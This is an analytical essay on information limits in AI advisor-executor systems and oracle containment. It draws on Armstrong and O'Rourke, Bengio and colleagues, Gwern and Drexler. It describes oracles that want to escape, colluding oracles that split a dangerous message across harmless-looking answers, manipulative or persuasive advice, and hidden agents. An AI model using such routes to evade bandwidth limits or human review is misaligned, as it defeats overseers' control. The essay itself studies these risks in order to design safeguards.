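Controlling some systems requires a constant supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which uncertainty about the state grows by a factor of at least 2^λ at every step. The controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If the uncertainty doubles each time, a thousand steps require at least 1,000 bits. A single ten-bit message can't supply them, so either the advisor must keep sending corrections or the executor must observe the system and correct itself.

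These results cover only part of what happens between an advisor and an executor. Touchette and Lloyd point out that control requires more than limiting entropy. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares the theory to a communication channel without memory. It leaves to future work the study of controllers that remember, learn and adapt.

Reducing uncertainty also differs from being able to choose the outcome. No similar rule limits a controller to one extra bit of choice for each bit it observes. Suppose a machine carries out a million-bit instruction only if the right 50-bit password comes with it. A controller that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it gets an average of about a billionth of a bit through per attempt. A controller that has observed the password gets all million bits through.

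A single bit can have a disproportionate effect. If a machine accepts only even-numbered instructions on some days and only odd-numbered ones on others, a sender who knows which kind of day it is can convey roughly twice as much information on average.

The password example is consistent with the entropy theorem. A locked machine that does nothing is already perfectly predictable, so the password lets the controller choose a different outcome without removing any uncertainty. The example is also consistent with the 2ᵇ bound, since selecting one particular million-bit instruction still requires sending a million bits. If someone has already loaded the instruction, the 50-bit password is enough to start it. The bound limits how unlikely an outcome the advisor can bring about, but not the size of that outcome.

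### Limits on length and limits on choice

An advice-only AI is often called an "oracle", meaning a system that can only answer questions, usually for a human reader. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern summarizes the concerns in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or use its answers to make the world easier to predict. People could also misuse an oracle that did neither. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with its users' aims.

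One response is to cap the number of bits the system can output. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping and that at least one message would make people release it. In their low-bandwidth design, people give the oracle a list of permitted answers that excludes every dangerous message. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

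For example, the oracle might choose which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week, which takes five bits. After the week, it receives the reward

(32 − rank of the chosen company) / 31,

so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward must depend only on the current answer. If it depended on a series of answers, the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones.

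Two oracles could do the same. In another example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people trust messages of up to five bits but need an answer from 1,024 possibilities, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two halves could form a dangerous ten-bit message. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that such collusion would need peculiar and fragile conditions and that people can easily disrupt it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example assumes the main condition, a common interest, because both oracles gain from the same escape. Their disagreement with Drexler is mainly about how easily developers can avoid giving oracles such an interest.

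A length limit protects people only if a random permitted message is unlikely to cause harm. That assumption may be reasonable for a human reader, since five random bits will rarely persuade anyone to release a dangerous machine. But if an executor is deciding whether to delete a database based on the message, a single bit can cause the harm. The shortest dangerous message can be much shorter for an executor than for a person, because the executor treats the message as an instruction and already has the means to carry it out.

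In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose restricting the system's freedom of choice instead. Their Scientist AI would receive a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is correct. It would keep no memory between questions, and it would be trained to give the single correct probability each time. They reason that if several answers were equally acceptable, a hidden agent could choose the one whose effects it preferred.

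This freedom depends on how many answers would pass as correct, not on the length of the answer. A probability with 20 decimal places takes about 66 bits to write down, but a system that always gives the one correct value has no choice to make. In practice, a neural network only approximates that value. If users couldn't detect errors of up to one percentage point in either direction, and the system reported probabilities in steps of a tenth of a point, 21 answers would pass as correct, leaving about 4.4 bits of choice. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the answers closer to the correct ones.

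An advice-only system has another kind of freedom when its predictions affect their own outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, it earns 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6, and exactly 10.5 when they read a prediction of 10.5.

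Their counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to make such predictions. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the prediction from everyone and later compares it with the actual result. The oracle earns a reward only for these hidden predictions, so its best prediction is 6, the profit if nobody reads the answer. In the simulation, its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those that people read. This design doesn't need to limit the length of answers, but it works only for questions whose answers a machine can check later. The Scientist AI could use a similar method by answering as if its output had no effect on the world.

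Bengio and colleagues also argue from bit counts that the Scientist AI itself is unlikely to have hidden aims. The system would favor short explanations of the data, and adding ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable before seeing the data. They expect elaborate agency to need many more bits than that. But the number of extra bits depends on what the explanation already contains. Any good explanation of the world has to describe people with goals, and a few extra bits might be enough to reuse such a description for a hidden agent. They acknowledge that the problem needs more research.

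### Who carries out the advice

A tool and an agent can differ only in the last step of a program. In a passage Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky describes both as software that calculates the best action, which a tool then displays and an agent executes. Google Maps, for instance, suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thinks even a very capable AI could work as a tool, and that it would have no reason to trick anyone.

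Gwern replies that the system includes the drivers, who ask for directions in order to follow them. When many do, the suggested routes change the traffic. He also expects people to replace tools with agents, because users want results rather than advice, and because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns better. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan may find that the plan should use the tool itself, since it is one of its owner's most capable resources.

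An advice-only system could therefore keep its design and still become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that agency has three components (the ability to act, goals, and intelligence) and that removing any one prevents most ways of losing control of an AI. But they acknowledge that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. An executor would follow these same steps. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes a similar point about language models that plan well but don't act, which it describes as an accelerant for the agents that will later use their plans.

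A person could read the advice before the executor acts on it. Careful review can do more than a length limit because it specifically removes harmful messages, which lowers the starting probability of harm.

Gwern gives several reasons to expect less from human review. A summary can leave out a plan's main disadvantage, and people check less carefully as they come to trust the system. Review also takes time. If a person takes up half the time of each decision, speeding up the rest of the process can at most double the overall speed. In competitive settings, this creates pressure to remove the person.

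Drexler thinks the pressure to automate is strong only for some decisions. Fast tactical choices, such as financial trades, favor automation. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent ones can instead give people excellent options to choose from. He would also divide large projects among separate AI services, none of which is tasked with optimizing the state of the world. Commercial advisors already send advice to executors without a person in between, which fits Gwern's prediction. But most of that advice concerns tactical steps in programming or research, which Drexler would also expect people to automate.

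Drexler adds that good advice need not be designed to persuade. A developer could select the plan with the best expected result *if the client carries it out*. Selecting the message with the best expected result *once the client has read it* also rewards messages that get the client to comply. The Advisor Models experiments used the second method, since the advisor's reward was the executor's score after reading the advice. That is a sensible way to improve scores, but it can teach an advisor to be persuasive as well as correct. Drexler warns that competition may favor systems with perversely appealing messages.

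Bengio and colleagues would place another AI between the advice and the action. It would estimate the probability of harm and block the advice if that probability exceeded a threshold. They say that this second system would need to be at least as capable as the one it checks, and that technical measures alone can't prevent deliberate misuse.

### Refusal, ignorance and everyday tasks

An executor's own training may lead it to refuse. Under the 2ᵇ bound, refusal lowers the starting probability of the requested behavior, but even a thousandfold reduction raises the minimum message length by only about ten bits, less than one token can carry.

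Protection therefore requires an executor that refuses a harmful request however the advisor words it. Current executors don't do this reliably, as the experiments on malicious advice and the attack on Hugging Face both showed. An executor that resists bad advice on one task may follow it on another.

The bound also assumes that the advisor has found the best message. An advisor that doesn't know the executor may need a lot of feedback to find it.

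This objection is less serious when the advisor uses ordinary language, because it can give instructions that any capable model follows. The objection applies more strongly to messages that depend on a particular executor's weaknesses, which a new advisor can't know.

A further objection is that raising a benchmark score isn't the same as controlling what happens in the world, and the small size of the gains supports this. The trained tax advisor, for example, multiplied GPT-5.2's probability of a correct answer by only 1.27, or 2⁰·³⁵, while making a one-in-a-million outcome nearly certain means multiplying its probability by about 2²⁰. Averages hide larger changes on individual questions, but the experiments mainly made likely successes somewhat more likely, on tasks the executors had been built to do.

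The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks, but nobody can say how much any one message contributed to it. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to choose an outcome that random advice almost never produces, limit the advisor to a fixed number of bits, and measure how often it achieves that outcome on a long task.

### Influence and control

An advisor has influence if its messages change what happens. A train timetable and a false rumor both have influence in this sense. Control also requires an aim that determines which outcome counts as success, a model of the executor good enough to predict how it will respond, and a way to notice and correct errors as the work proceeds.

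Writing advice doesn't by itself give a system a goal. A user may supply one for a single task, and training on rewards can produce an advisor whose messages consistently favor high scores, but this doesn't show that it has a goal beyond its current task. Bengio and colleagues try to exclude such goals through training, while Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle has a dangerous one and try to make the oracle harmless. Length limits are useful mainly in the second case, because a system without a goal of its own wouldn't use spare bits to pursue one.

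A pure advisor usually has a partial model of the executor. Some of it comes from general knowledge of how language models respond to instructions, and training with a particular executor adds more. The advisors that became less effective with new executors had evidently learned things that were true only of the old ones.

An advisor limited to a single message can't respond if the executor misunderstands the message or meets an unexpected obstacle. An advisor that sees the results and writes again can correct errors, but only as long as someone keeps consulting it and the executor keeps following its advice. In Anthropic's product, the executor decides when to consult the advisor, and therefore when the advisor can correct it.

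The advisor can leave the correction to the executor by giving it a goal instead of a list of steps. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees sends it a few bits, and the thermostat then measures the temperature thousands of times and switches the heating on and off for months. The person controls the temperature because the thermostat keeps to the setting and because they can change it later. An advisor that sends a capable executor one message can also set the goal for a long task, but it can't change that goal later. It also depends entirely on the executor to keep pursuing the goal after reading everything else the task brings into its context.
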